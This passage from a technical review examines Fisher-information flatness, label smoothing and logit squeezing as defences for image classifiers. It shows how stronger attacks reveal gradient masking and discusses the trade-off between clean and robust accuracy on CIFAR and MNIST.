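Jia and Su (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, summarise F by the logarithm of its determinant (the product of its eigenvalues). Near a minimum where F equals the Hessian, a small shift v in the weights raises the loss by about ½vᵀFv. The weights at which the loss rises by less than a fixed amount fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det F, so a smaller determinant means a wider basin. They also prove a bound on the expected loss on new data that tightens as the determinant falls.

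The determinant is hard to estimate. With one gradient per training image, the estimated matrix has no more positive eigenvalues than there are images. Large networks have far more weights than training images, so the estimated determinant is zero. Jia and Su instead take small random groups of images, compute the log-determinant of the matrix of inner products between each group's gradients, and average over groups.

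They tested the measure on ResNet-20 networks that all fitted CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but had different test errors. The differences came from adding randomly labelled images, changing the augmentation or changing the batch size. The determinant tracked test error in all three cases, but a measure of how fast the softmax output changes with the image tracked it in none. This is further evidence that generalisation and sensitivity to the input are different properties.

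Their regulariser doesn't minimise the determinant, because that would put too much effort into the smallest eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, halving the smaller one halves the determinant but barely changes the trace. They minimise the trace instead, which limits the determinant because the geometric mean of the eigenvalues never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Each batch is split into eight groups, and for each group with average gradient gᵢ the penalty is

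L(θ) − L(θ − t gᵢ) ≈ t‖gᵢ‖²

where L is the loss on that group and t = 0.0001. This avoids second derivatives, but the gradients use the training labels, so the penalty belongs to the empirical Fisher. Those gradients don't have mean zero for each image, and the products between images no longer average out. The result is closer to a penalty on the ordinary batch gradient, which Jastrzębski and colleagues found worse than the Fisher Penalty in four of five settings at a small learning rate.

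| Network and data | Test error without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN, CIFAR-10 | 8.52% | 7.55% |
| Plain CNN, CIFAR-100 | 31.12% | 29.27% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.50% | 7.89% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.61% | 4.37% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.54% | 22.23% |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels | 35.52% | 34.99% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small, and the one for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 is less than two standard errors over five runs. On the ImageNet network, each regularised update took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

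Jia and Su turned on the regulariser only after the first drop in the learning rate, because it caused large numerical errors early in training. This is the opposite of the advice for the Fisher Penalty. One possible reason for the difference is that their networks started at conventional, fairly large learning rates, which, according to Jastrzębski and colleagues, already keep the trace small early in training.

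### Why label smoothing makes a minimum exist

The theory behind the determinant needs a minimum with positive curvature, and one-hot labels do not provide one. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss further, and F shrinks towards zero along the way. For the last layer alone, the trace for one image is

‖h‖² (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

where h is the vector of features that the layer receives. With ten classes, the factor in brackets is about 0.19 when the correct class has probability 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.999. In other layers the derivatives of the logits may grow as the weights grow, but the softmax factor falls exponentially with the logit gap and eventually wins. The flatness of a network trained on one-hot labels therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

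Smoothed labels put the minimum at a finite logit gap. When p equals the smoothed target q on every image, each image's loss has zero gradient, but F remains positive. F also equals the Hessian there, for any architecture, because their difference, like that between G and the input Hessian, is weighted by pₖ − qₖ, which is zero when p = q. Jia and Su assume label smoothing throughout their analysis for this reason. They must also assume that the network fits its targets exactly, which weight decay would prevent.

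Label smoothing does not minimise F. The factor in the last-layer trace is 0.171 at the minimum when α = 0.1, and 0.85 when α = 0.77, the strength that matches the output penalty with μ = 0.02. For features of the same length, smoothing makes the last layer more sensitive to its weights than saturation would. But the features may also shrink, as Ko and colleagues found, so the formula doesn't determine whether the whole network becomes flatter.

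In practice, Jia and Su depart from this theory by replacing the smoothed label with the one-hot label when they calculate gradients. They do this to save computation, on the grounds that the two labels are very close. But at an exact fit with α = 0.1, the squared last-layer gradient for the one-hot label is 0.009‖h‖², 19 times smaller than the trace of F. They also train without label smoothing in their reported experiments, though they say that results with it were very similar. The measured improvements are therefore empirical results with little support from the theory.

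### Flat weights and altered inputs

Intuitively, flatness should help against attacks. If the first layer computes Wx, changing the image x by δ has the same effect as changing W by Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². A loss that hardly changes when the weights change might then hardly change when the image does.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, develop this argument for the last layer. They measure sharpness as the trace of that layer's F times its squared weight norm. They multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by up to 50, which made the loss much flatter around the original images. Under a weak attack, the loss then stayed almost constant at first and later rose steeply. But this scaling does not move any decision boundary, so the flat region is an effect of saturation.

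During a PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. Flatness at a single image therefore does not indicate whether the prediction is correct.

Martin and Elster used the trace of F to detect attacked images. A randomly chosen attacked image had a larger trace than an unaltered one about 94 per cent of the time on MNIST, 86 per cent on a set of fruit photographs and 79 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 attack changed pixels by less than 2/255, so it may have left many images near the decision boundary, where F is large. A stronger attack that makes the classifier confidently wrong could escape detection.

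Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness guarantees robustness locally, but Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disputes even this local guarantee. Walter and colleagues' bound on the rise in loss drops the gradient term, which is valid only if every image's loss has zero gradient, whereas a minimum of the training loss requires only the average gradient to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two labelled with one class and one with the other, so the best predicted probability for the majority class is 2/3. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss for the majority label by 0.00232, over 210 times what the bound allows. Fitting smoothed labels exactly would remove this objection for the smoothed loss, because each image's gradient would then be zero.

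Opazo also derives a valid bound that keeps the gradient term, but it bounds changes to the last layer's features. To bound changes to the image, we would also need to know how fast the features change with the image, which F for the last layer doesn't measure.

Penalties on weight sensitivity can also target ordinary changes in the data. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, penalise weights whose sensitivity differs between the kinds of images used in training. They report 66.7 per cent average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds, higher than all the methods they compared. This result provides little evidence about flatness because the penalty targets differences in sensitivity.

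More direct evidence comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights are perturbed. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that this can improve adversarial robustness without attacks during training. The evaluation used an l2 limit of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

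## Does label smoothing withstand strong attacks?

Several groups reported in 2019 that label smoothing made networks much harder to attack while adding almost no training time. Stronger attacks later removed nearly all of that robustness. Smoothing works slightly better when added to adversarial training.

### Early reports of robustness

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with l∞ changes of up to 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. They spread the probability taken from the correct class over the wrong classes only, so their strength of 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.011. This small amount of smoothing raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1 to 38.3 per cent. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as they increased the smoothing.

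With a well-chosen smoothing strength, the smoothed network scored 54.7 per cent under FGSM and 41.7 per cent under ten steps of PGD. An adversarially trained network scored 50.5 and 46.1 per cent. Smoothing seemed to provide most of the benefit of adversarial training without attacks during training, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point.

The result at strength 0.01 is suspicious because the target confidence in the correct class is still 99 per cent, and it is hard to see why such a small change would move the decision boundaries far from the images. Summers and Dinneen call the effect remarkable but do not explain it. They saw something similar with mixup, which also softens labels. Mixup raised FGSM accuracy to 30.8 per cent, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD stayed at zero.

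The benefit did not carry over to other datasets either. Under 20 steps of PGD, their smoothed networks scored 0.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 per cent on SVHN, where the perturbation limit was 12/255. They also cite Kurakin and colleagues, who found that a little label smoothing on ImageNet lowered robustness by about 1 per cent.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, varied how label smoothing distributes the probability it takes from the true class. Their adversarial version gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, which raises the loss most. A second-best version gives it to the most likely wrong class, and a Boltzmann version spreads it over the wrong classes, with more weight on the less likely ones. They report that smoothing in general improved robustness and that which version they used made no major difference.

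For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the CW attack was 1.5 per cent with ordinary training. At strength 0.4, it was 15.9 per cent with uniform smoothing, 20.5 with the adversarial version and 23.1 with the Boltzmann version. Goibert and Dohmatob largely undermine this result in a footnote, where they concede that more iterations of the attack "would have broken the models". They also had no adversarially trained ResNet-18 for comparison, because training one took too long.

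### The gap and the gradient

What would smoothing have to do to make an image harder to attack? Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, answer this with a linear approximation. Let z_y be the correct logit and z_j a rival. A small change δ alters the gap between them by about δᵀ(∇z_y − ∇z_j). If the attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε, the gap can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in ∇z_y − ∇z_j. The rival therefore catches up at

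ε = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The class with the smallest ratio sets the distance to the boundary. Rescaling all the logits changes neither the ratio nor the boundary.

Label smoothing sets the numerator. A network that fits its smoothed targets exactly has a gap of

log(1 + K(1−α)/α)

With ten classes, this logit gap is log 91, or about 4.5, at α = 0.1, and 0.75 at α = 0.9. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports similar values in CIFAR-10 networks. Logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. The widest gap fell from about 20 to 5 and then to 0.8. For the boundary to move further from a typical image, the gradient would have to shrink by a factor of more than 4 at α = 0.1 and more than 25 at α = 0.9.

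Shafahi and colleagues made this comparison, which Ko and colleagues had left out, on MNIST at α = 0.75. The smaller gap more than offset the smaller gradient, so the estimated distance to the boundary fell slightly. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap, but it reduced the gradient far more, which is why it helped.

Goibert and Dohmatob use a version of the formula with 1 in place of the gap, and conclude that a smaller gradient makes a network more robust. Under that version, dividing every logit by ten would make a network ten times as robust without moving any decision boundary.

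The formula also relies on the network being nearly linear out to the boundary. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55.0 per cent accuracy at 8/255, and the measured accuracy under FGSM was 56.2 per cent. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at a limit of 0.3, it predicted 56.7 per cent, but the measured accuracy was 95.3 per cent. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient at the image, so the close match on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that the formula predicts accuracy under an attack with more steps.

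### Adding Gaussian noise

Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing became much more effective when they also trained on noisy images. They tested logit squeezing in the same way. It adds β times the overall size of the logits to the loss, so like label smoothing it favours small gaps between logits. The table shows results for MNIST networks under 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.3. The training noise has standard deviation 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

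| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 99.09% | 11.24% |
| Label smoothing only, α = 0.75 | 99.37% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.23% | 78.35% |
| Logit squeezing only, β = 2 | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Their explanation is that smoothing flattens the network only at the training images, while an attacker moves off the thin surface on which natural images lie. Training with noise makes the network match the smoothed targets off that surface too, where the theorem of Ko and colleagues guarantees no protection. With noise, smoothing shrank the gradients of the logits and aligned them with one another, so lowering the correct logit tended to lower the other logits too.

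On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues claimed to match or beat adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, once using cross-entropy and once the CW loss, which is based on the difference between the largest incorrect logit and the correct one. In the table, the noise level is in grey levels out of 255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss |
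|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing α = 0.8, noise 30 | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Smoothing α = 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing α = 0.95, noise 40, longer training | 86.12% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Squeezing β = 10, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

An attacker can choose the loss, so the lower of the two figures matters. By that measure, none of Shafahi and colleagues' label-smoothed networks beat adversarial training, and the best reached 43.0 per cent. The claim depends on logit squeezing, which lost its advantage under a longer attack. The squeezed network's accuracy under the CW loss fell from 49.7 per cent at 20 steps to 45.3 at 40, 42.4 at 100 and 40.9 at 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that it is then less robust than the adversarially trained network, though they still describe the decline as slight.

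A squeezed CIFAR-100 network showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 37.1 per cent under a seven-step attack to 26.0 per cent under a 200-step attack, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 20.1 to 16.5 per cent. The squeezed network remained more accurate, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline because it had trained on attacks of only two steps.

### Signs of gradient masking

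Several comparisons can reveal gradient masking:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step, because it searches the same region more thoroughly.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that sees only the network's outputs, because it has more information.
- For the same reason, a direct attack should beat examples transferred from another network.
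- A larger size limit should lower accuracy, eventually to zero or close to it.
- Extra steps, new starting points or a different loss should make little difference once an attack has converged.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) similarly recommends, based on an earlier checklist, using varied and adaptive attacks and verifying that they have converged.

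Label smoothing fails most of these comparisons. Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the smoothing strength that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, and compared it with a network adversarially trained at a perturbation size of 8/255. In the table, the MultiTargeted attack aims at a different wrong class at each of 18 restarts. Auto-PGD is the part of AutoAttack that uses the cross-entropy loss. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) picks 20 starting points at which the network's logits differ widely.

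| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps of ε/20 | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI | 0.15% | 49.13% |

FGSM's single step lowers the smoothed network's accuracy more than 20 small steps do, which should not happen if the gradient is a good guide. Better attacks reduce its accuracy from 75 per cent to almost zero. The adversarially trained network's accuracy varies by at most 8 points across the eight attacks, and by at most 4 without FGSM.

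Summers and Dinneen ran two strong attacks on their own network and found nearly the same result. They ran the gradient-free SPSA attack on a sample of 1,000 images.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% |

The smoothed network was about a quarter as accurate under a gradient-free attack as under 20 steps of PGD. The ordinarily trained network had zero accuracy under both strong attacks, so smoothing may have added a little real robustness, but no more than about 7 points. Fu and colleagues' result of 0.15 per cent suggests that even this gain might disappear under ODI.

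Accuracy fell as Summers and Dinneen added attack steps, but it mostly rose when Fu and colleagues did the same. The step size probably explains the difference. Summers and Dinneen kept it fixed at about 2/255, so more steps meant a longer search. Fu and colleagues made each step smaller as they added steps, which made the attack more likely to get stuck near its starting point.

The MNIST results of Goibert and Dohmatob fail the size-limit test. With a smoothing strength of just 0.005, a small convolutional network kept 81.7 per cent accuracy under BIM at a limit of 0.2 and 81.5 per cent at a limit of 0.4. On pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 lets the attacker turn black into dark grey and white into light grey, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 49.8 per cent over the same range, as one would expect. Doubling the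 limit barely lowered the smoothed network's accuracy, so BIM almost certainly missed adversarial examples that exist.

Shafahi and colleagues applied the same test to their squeezed CIFAR-10 network, and it passed. Its accuracy fell to 14.5 per cent at a limit of 50/255 and to zero at 255/255. This rules out a complete failure of the attack, but the same network lost nearly 9 points when PGD took 1,000 steps instead of 20. Nine random restarts lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the number of steps mattered more here than the starting point. They also found that the loss was smooth along random directions, but this is weak evidence because moving in a random direction hardly affects the predictions of most networks.

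The evidence on transferred attacks is mixed. Fu and colleagues report that label smoothing cannot defend against examples made on an ordinary network. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST tests, smoothed networks classified fewer than 30 per cent of such examples correctly unless training included noise. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, transferred examples made with ten steps of PGD and measured 66.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 26.8 per cent for an undefended network. When they made examples on a second smoothed network and increased the steps to 1,000, accuracy fell only from 67.3 to 60.8 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the smoothed network did only slightly better than the undefended one, at 37.0 per cent against 33.3.

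### How the gradient misleads

This masking differs from the saturation of very confident networks. At α = 0.9, the ideal probability of the correct class is only 0.19, so the softmax is far from saturated and the gradient does not round to zero.

One explanation fits most of the results. Smoothing trains the network to produce nearly the same small gap for every image, and Summers and Dinneen observed unusually consistent logits. If the gap is almost constant in a small region around an image, the gradient there reflects only minor fluctuations. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes full-size steps in response to these fluctuations and can get stuck among them. A large step or a new starting point moves the attack away from them, to where the gap closes. Fu and colleagues found that new starting points helped attackers most, followed by larger steps and then new losses. This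 ranking is tentative because the attacks they compared also differed in other ways.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way an attack can fail. The margin loss is the top wrong logit minus the correct logit, so the attack follows the sum of two gradients, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct one. If the two point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

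Their illustration has one input and two classes. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly and the wrong logit slowly, so the margin loss rises at first and the attack moves right until it reaches the size limit, with the input still correctly classified. Moving left would raise both logits, but the wrong one would eventually exceed the correct one. On one real defence, they found that an attack could succeed by raising the correct logit.

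They name label smoothing as one of the major causes of this imbalance and say that the usual checks for masking do not detect it. Smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so the wrong class with the highest logit at the original image may be close to arbitrary. This could explain why targeting each class in turn, with restarts, cut the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network from 74 to 25 per cent.

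Ma and colleagues' attack first follows one of the margin loss's two terms, alternating between them across restarts, and then follows the full loss. They tested it on 17 defences based on adversarial training. For six of them, it lowered accuracy by over 2 points more than the best existing single attack did. Imbalance can therefore also affect defences with real robustness, though the errors are much smaller than for smoothing alone.

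More recent evidence on networks without adversarial training supports the same conclusion, although less directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image classifiers and found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all those without adversarial training to below 10 per cent. The study preferred a milder attack because AutoAttack left too little accuracy to compare.

*DeepTrust* (2025) reports that smoothing with soft labels at a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved Android malware detection when attackers altered the features of malicious apps, while high weights made it worse. However, the soft part came from the predictions of a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees), so it carried information about each app that a uniform distribution lacks.

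### The same signs in the output Fisher penalty

At μ = 0.02, the penalty of Shen and colleagues, Σₖ 1/pₖ, has the same ideal prediction as label smoothing with α ≈ 0.77. Fu and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD became substantial above α = 0.3 and peaked at 0.9. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier toward predictions in the range where ordinary PGD overestimated robustness most.

Shen and colleagues' spectral attack was less effective against the penalised network than examples transferred from the ordinary network. At size 1, the attack found no adversarial examples, but the transferred examples fooled the penalised network on some images.

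The results for the other attacks look more reliable, since the iterated attacks needed smaller changes than the single-step ones. But iterated attacks were also stronger against Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network, whose accuracy was 54.7 per cent under FGSM and 34.4 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. Its low robustness became clear only under 1,000 steps of PGD or a gradient-free attack. Shen and colleagues did not test a gradient-free attack, so the gains they measured could be much smaller under stronger attacks.

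The closest available comparison is the MNIST network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with α = 0.75 and no noise. It misclassified every image under PGD at a limit of 0.3. The penalised network misclassified images after an average change of 0.11, so it too was probably weak at 0.3. But the two networks differ in design, and the Fisher penalty penalises overconfident predictions more strongly, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the penalty would withstand strong attacks. Running AutoAttack on matched networks, one trained with each method, would be a much better test.

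### Label smoothing within adversarial training

Label smoothing doesn't have to provide the robustness when it is used alongside adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim tested it in TRADES and in their own method, ARoW, which gives more weight to the KL term on images whose predictions an attack can easily change. They smoothed only the labels in the clean cross-entropy term. The table shows results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with averages and standard errors over three runs.

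| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.86 ± 0.09% | 54.31 ± 0.08% |
| TRADES with smoothing | 86.33 ± 0.08% | 54.66 ± 0.08% |
| ARoW | 86.83 ± 0.16% | 55.01 ± 0.10% |
| ARoW with smoothing | 87.65 ± 0.02% | 55.15 ± 0.14% |

Label smoothing raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.35 points for TRADES, about three times the standard error, and by 0.14 points for ARoW, less than one standard error. So smoothing seems to help slightly, or at least do no harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that it makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, which matters because the KL term uses them.

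Summers and Dinneen reported a larger benefit from a combination of methods. They began with adversarial logit pairing, which adds the squared distance between the clean logits z and the attacked logits z′ to the loss of adversarial training. Expanding the square gives

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² − 2zᵀz′ + ‖z′‖²

The first and last terms are logit squeezing, and only the middle term makes the two sets of logits agree. In a test of how much the squeezing contributes, adding a squeezing penalty to plain adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of the improvement from logit pairing. Adding the penalty to logit pairing itself gave no further gain.

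Summers and Dinneen's final method combined separate squeezing and pairing terms with label smoothing and mixup, all within adversarial training. Under 1,000 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, it scored 51.1 per cent, against 48.3 for logit pairing and 45.2 for plain adversarial training. Under SPSA, the three methods scored 47.9, 46.1 and 45.4 per cent, so the combined method's lead over plain adversarial training fell from 5.9 points to 2.5. With 1,000 test images, each SPSA figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of the remaining lead could be due to chance. Summers and Dinneen conclude that logit pairing and their own method probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot detect.

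Gradient masking is a greater danger when the attacks used in training are weak. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with a deliberately flawed method that combines single-step adversarial training, a large random start and label smoothing. The smoothing masks the network's gradients, which makes the network appear highly robust. The paper also cites earlier work in which moderate smoothing during adversarial training improved robustness and excessive smoothing reduced it.

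Recent work has mostly turned to soft labels that depend on the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes two common sources of these labels, a separate teacher network and an average of the network's own earlier predictions. Labels from either source can raise robust accuracy and reduce robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The paper notes that these effects still lack a unified explanation. The labels encode which wrong classes an image resembles, information that neither uniform smoothing nor Σₖ 1/pₖ provides.

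## What these defences cost in accuracy and elsewhere

Almost every defence that resists strong attacks misclassifies more clean images than ordinary training does. Some of this drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, and some depends on the penalty. Softer predictions also affect privacy and calibration, which accuracy does not measure.

### Why a flatter classifier may make more mistakes

A classifier is robust at an image only if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of that image. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods overlap, so no classifier can be robustly right on both. If all pairs of images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists in principle. But its decision boundary may be so intricate that a network of limited size can't learn it from a limited number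 of images.

A limit on sensitivity also restricts how confident the network can be on similar images of different classes. Suppose there are two classes and λ_max(G) is at most Λ everywhere. The Fisher–Rao distance between a probability of 0.9 for one class and 0.9 for the other is 1.85, so the network can be that confident on two images of different classes only if they are at least 1.85/√Λ apart. It can still classify closer pairs correctly with less confidence, but this raises the cross-entropy. Training has to balance these increases in loss across all the images, and may leave some misclassified.

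### A Gaussian model of the trade-off

Picot and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two equally common classes of points in the plane. The classes have means c and −c and the same covariance matrix Σ. A logistic classifier without a constant term chooses a class from the sign of wᵀx. Only the direction of w matters for accuracy, so let w have length 1. For the first class, wᵀx has mean m = wᵀc and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw), and an attack of l2 length ε can lower it by ε. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

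clean accuracy = Φ(m/s)

robust accuracy = Φ((m − ε)/s)

In their example, ε is 0.1 and c is (−0.0218, 0.0425). The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.146 and the second 0.065. The table gives their two extreme classifiers and the one that maximises the average of the two accuracies, calculated from the same formulas.

| Choice of w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best clean accuracy | 78.4% | 18.3% |
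| Best average | 74.8% | 23.2% |
| Best robust accuracy | 60.8% | 30.9% |

The directions between the first and last rows form the Pareto-optimal set, in which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. The trade-off depends on the unequal spread of the data. If the spread were the same in every direction, s would be constant, and the w with the largest m would be best for both.

Picot and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for a given clean accuracy, based on the eigenvalues of Σ. At 78.4 per cent clean accuracy, robust accuracy must lie between 18.1 and 54.4 per cent. The bounds apply to any linear classifier, however it was trained, so we can't use them to tell which training loss gives the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

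### Does FIRE reach every best trade-off?

The FIRE paper gives a numerical experiment, rather than the proof its introduction claims, to show that FIRE reaches all the Pareto-optimal points and other methods do not. Picot and colleagues drew 10,000 points per class, minimised each loss for many values of λ, and plotted the accuracies. FIRE's curve covered the whole Pareto-optimal set, while TRADES missed a segment that included the best average accuracy. The squared Hellinger distance covered only about half the set, even though it always rises and falls with the Fisher–Rao distance.

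The limit of a very strong penalty can be worked out by hand. When w is small (and no longer of length 1), the cross-entropy is about log 2 − ½wᵀc, and FIRE's penalty is about ¼λε²‖w‖². Their sum is smallest at

w = c/(λε²)

For TRADES the penalty is half as large and the resulting weights are 2c/(λε²). Both methods therefore give weights in the direction of c, with 75.4 per cent clean accuracy and 22.6 per cent robust accuracy. The average of these two figures is within a percentage point of the best average, which TRADES reportedly failed to reach, so its gap may come from the optimiser or the chosen values of λ rather than the KL divergence.

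The limit is also far from the most robust classifier in the table. FIRE could have reached that classifier only at an intermediate λ or at a local minimum. Picot and colleagues describe their minimisation as local.

### When the penalty is too strong

As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every predicted probability approaches ½. At λ = 100, a point at the mean of its class gets a probability of about 0.5006 for the correct class. Picot and colleagues say that in this limit the model is practically independent of its input and classifies poorly.

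The probabilities do become independent of the input, but clean accuracy in this linear model stays at 75.4 per cent until the weights are exactly zero, because the sign of wᵀx doesn't depend on the length of w. At λ = 100, however, using the input lowers the total loss by only about 0.0006 compared with ignoring it. In a deep network trained on small random batches, gradient noise could easily obscure such a small benefit, and the network could then fall to chance accuracy.

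Plain adversarial training reaches zero weights in this example without any λ. The mean c has length 0.048, so the average evidence for the correct class is at most 0.048‖w‖. An attack removes 0.1‖w‖, which is more than that, so any nonzero w raises the loss. Picot and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it gave the trivial solution.

The collapse also shows how extreme the example is. The attack is twice as long as the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have 50 per cent accuracy, both clean and robust, which beats the model's best average of the two, 49.0 per cent. The logistic classifier can't do this because it has no constant term. With ε = 0.02 instead of 0.1, the trade-off almost vanishes, and the classifier with the best clean accuracy has robust accuracy within 0.1 points of the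 best.

The model shows that a trade-off can exist, but not how large it should be on photographs. Image benchmarks use perturbation limits small enough to leave the correct label clear, and a deep network can rely on different features for different images, while a linear classifier must use one direction for all of them. FIRE's tests on CIFAR-10 over many values of λ are better evidence about deep networks. At equal robustness, FIRE's clean accuracy was at most one point higher than that of TRADES.

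### Does only the largest probability matter?

Shen and colleagues defend softer predictions by arguing that only the ranking of the classes matters. In the linear model, shrinking the weights by a common factor softens the predictions without changing any answers, but in a deep network, softening the predictions may change some answers too.

All images share the network's weights, so a change that softens the prediction for one image can alter the ranking of classes for another. The output Fisher penalty makes this more likely because its gradient on images the network classifies very confidently is much larger than the cross-entropy gradient can be on misclassified ones. A training step may therefore soften the prediction for an easy image and worsen the prediction for a hard one. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures for the penalty can't show whether this happens, because they cover only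 MNIST, where almost every image is easy. The closest evidence from a harder data set is Yamasaki and Tanaka's finding that strong label smoothing (α = 0.8) raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 7.8 to 9.5 per cent.

The number of classes also matters. With K classes and a strong penalty, the ideal gap between the correct logit and the others is roughly 1/(2μK). At μ = 0.02, the gap is about 0.25 for 100 classes and 0.025 for 1,000. The correct class still ranks first, but with 1,000 classes an error of 0.03 in one logit is enough to change the answer. Such errors would be harmless only if they shrank along with the gap.

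The argument also holds only if nobody uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose a car's classifier distinguishes ten road signs, and missing a stop sign is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. With μ = 0.02, the ideal prediction gives every wrong class a probability of 7.7 per cent, so the car would stop at every sign, even though the classifier always gives the correct sign the highest probability.

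### Clean accuracy and robustness by method

The table shows changes in percentage points from each baseline. The tests differ greatly in difficulty, so only the AutoAttack rows with the same baseline are directly comparable.

| Method and source | Data and baseline | Clean accuracy | Robustness | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Fisher penalty, Shen and colleagues | MNIST, ordinary training | about −0.2 | PGD needs a change 1.5 times as large | Weak attacks |
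| Label smoothing, Summers and Dinneen | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.5 | +7.2 | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| DiGN, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.7 | +30.6 | Random noise, no attack |
| Input Fisher trace, Helland and VanHoudnos | CIFAR-10, several defences | among the two lowest | better than no defence, worse than adversarial training | PGD, 50 steps |
| CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −11.5 | +38.5 | AutoAttack |
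| TRADES, Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | −2.8 | +8.1 | AutoAttack |
| FIRE, Picot and colleagues | CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | −1.6 | +7.4 | AutoAttack |
| Smoothing within TRADES, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TRADES | +0.47 | +0.35 | AutoAttack |

The methods that lowered clean accuracy only slightly either gained little against strong attacks or were not properly tested. The small losses for TRADES and FIRE are relative to plain adversarial training, which already lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 points.

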